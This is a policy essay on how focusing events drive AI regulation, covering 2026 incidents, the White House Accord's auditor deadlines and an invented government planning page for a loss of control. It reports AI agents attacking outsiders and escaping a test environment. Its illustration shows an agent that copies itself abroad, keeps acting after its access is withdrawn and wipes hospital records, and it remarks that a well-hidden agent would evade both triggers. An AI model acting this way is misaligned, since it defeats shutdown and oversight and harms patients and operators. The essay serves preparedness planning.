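Many reforms happen only after something goes wrong. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes tend to happen when three things coincide: people notice a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the politics are favourable. A *focusing event*, meaning a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda, can create this opportunity, which may be brief.

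Thomas Birkland tested the idea in the 1990s on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that an event mattered more when an organised group was ready to use it. American earthquake scientists and engineers had long campaigned for safer buildings, and they used each earthquake to press their case. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year, ending about 14 years of deadlock.

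Several such events happened in 2026. The table includes some of the actions that followed, mostly from LaCasse (2026), *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

| Event | What came next | Had work already begun? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent attacks Hugging Face, July | Senator Josh Hawley plans an inquiry and sends OpenAI 16 questions | No |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, September | Three senators from both parties negotiate a safety bill | Not clear |
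| The same two events | California's governor signs laws on independent verification and AI auditors | Yes, legislators had been considering both since 2025 |
| OpenAI agents escape a test environment again, September | OpenAI pauses training for a second time | Yes, it had paused before |
| Further attacks by AI agents, autumn | British ministers propose the clause on inspecting AI companies | Yes, the cyber bill was already in Parliament |

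Only the second row has direct evidence of cause. People with knowledge of the talks told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the senators' bill. In the other rows, the order of events suggests a causal link, but the approaching midterm elections and company lobbying may also have contributed. OpenAI urged Congress in September to pass safety legislation.

The actions that went furthest were ones that somebody had already prepared or that one organisation could take alone. Chatham House, the foreign policy institute, similarly finds that crises tend to speed up existing mechanisms rather than create new ones, and recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law to ban superintelligence and set up monitoring powers, is one example of this kind of preparation. Opponents of a ban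 could prepare their own draft, perhaps limited to incident reporting.

Even when a text is ready, legislators may not adopt its toughest parts. An earlier California bill would have required a "kill switch" that let developers shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and neither California law requires one.

Relying on focusing events, such as disasters, to prompt action on the worst dangers would be reckless. In July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, called for international rules to prevent an "AI Hiroshima", according to the OECD's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Governments agreed the main treaties on nuclear weapons only after two cities had been destroyed. With AI, the event that gets everyone's attention could be a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

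### What did the White House Accord promise?

The largest set of company commitments that autumn was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for some of them. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

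Dates make promises easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. But the commitments are voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company merely for missing a deadline. If a company falsely claimed to have met one, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against it for deceiving the public, but the company would still have no auditor.

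The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may start without knowing what to check against. Each company will apparently choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the client. California's new laws try to address this conflict of interest. The state must designate independent organisations by 2028 to assess new models, and set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered firms may not sell the audits that the law covers. A company could join the Accord in good faith and still go two years without an audit that meets any public standard.

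### A worked example

The page below is an illustration, not a government document, and its scenario, times and figures are invented. It describes what Apollo Research calls a bounded loss of control.

| Part of the entry | Loss of control of an AI agent (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A company that maintains hospital software uses an AI agent to update it. The agent copies itself to rented servers abroad and continues changing the software after the company withdraws its access. Sixty hospitals lose their patient records for two weeks. Nobody knows how many copies are running. |
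| Score | None yet. Officials will publish their reasons and try again in 12 months. |
| Owner | The science secretary. The Cabinet Office shares the planning and leads the response. |
| Trigger 1 | An agent acts against an outsider, or gains access that nobody gave it. The developer or operator tells the government within 24 hours. |
| Trigger 2 | Four hours after trying, the operator cannot confirm that every copy has stopped, or an essential service has failed. Ministers meet the same day. |
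| First-day actions | The operator cancels the agent's passwords and saves its logs. Hospitals switch to paper. The AI Security Institute identifies the model, and the National Cyber Security Centre checks whether any government defences run on it. Cloud companies search for copies. The Foreign Office warns other governments. |
| Money | £3 million a year for staff and one exercise. |
| Exercise and audit | A one-day exercise with two developers and ten hospitals. An outside auditor publishes the results within six months, including how long it took to confirm that the agent had stopped. |
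| Gaps | No tested power to make a developer suspend a model within hours. No agreement with cloud companies abroad. No public name for the official in charge on the first day. |

The first-day actions draw on a guide to out-of-control agents that three American agencies published in October 2026. *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* (Belfiore, 2026) lists the guide's five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The guide covers agents that go wrong during training or testing, whereas the agent in this scenario is already in use.

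Anyone who proposes a trigger should try it on past cases. The July test at the AI Security Institute would have set off the first trigger, because an agent acted against outsiders. It would probably not have set off the second, because staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Those results seem about right. But if agents commit small trespasses every day, the first trigger would produce more reports than officials could handle, and they would have to add a minimum level of harm. An agent good enough at hiding would set off neither trigger, because both depend on somebody noticing it.

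### What to ask each politician for

The same page supports a different request for each politician, depending on what that person can do without anyone else's permission.

A minister could be asked to publish which post takes charge on the first day. This needs no new law and costs almost nothing. It would also supply information missing from Narayan's answer when a parliamentarian asked him how the government coordinated its preparations. Asking for the exercise first would be more ambitious, but a minister can easily agree to an exercise in principle without appointing anyone to organise it.

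A committee chair could be asked to hold one hearing on whether officials could carry out these first-day actions now. The chair could call the AI Security Institute, a developer, a cloud company and a hospital manager, and go through the row one action at a time. The hospital manager may be the most useful witness, since the others have more reason to say their part is ready.

In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government would legislate on AI "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". A backbencher could table a written question asking him what evidence would show a serious gap in preparations for loss of control. If he replied that an incident like the one in Trigger 2 would qualify, the government would have said in advance what would make it act.
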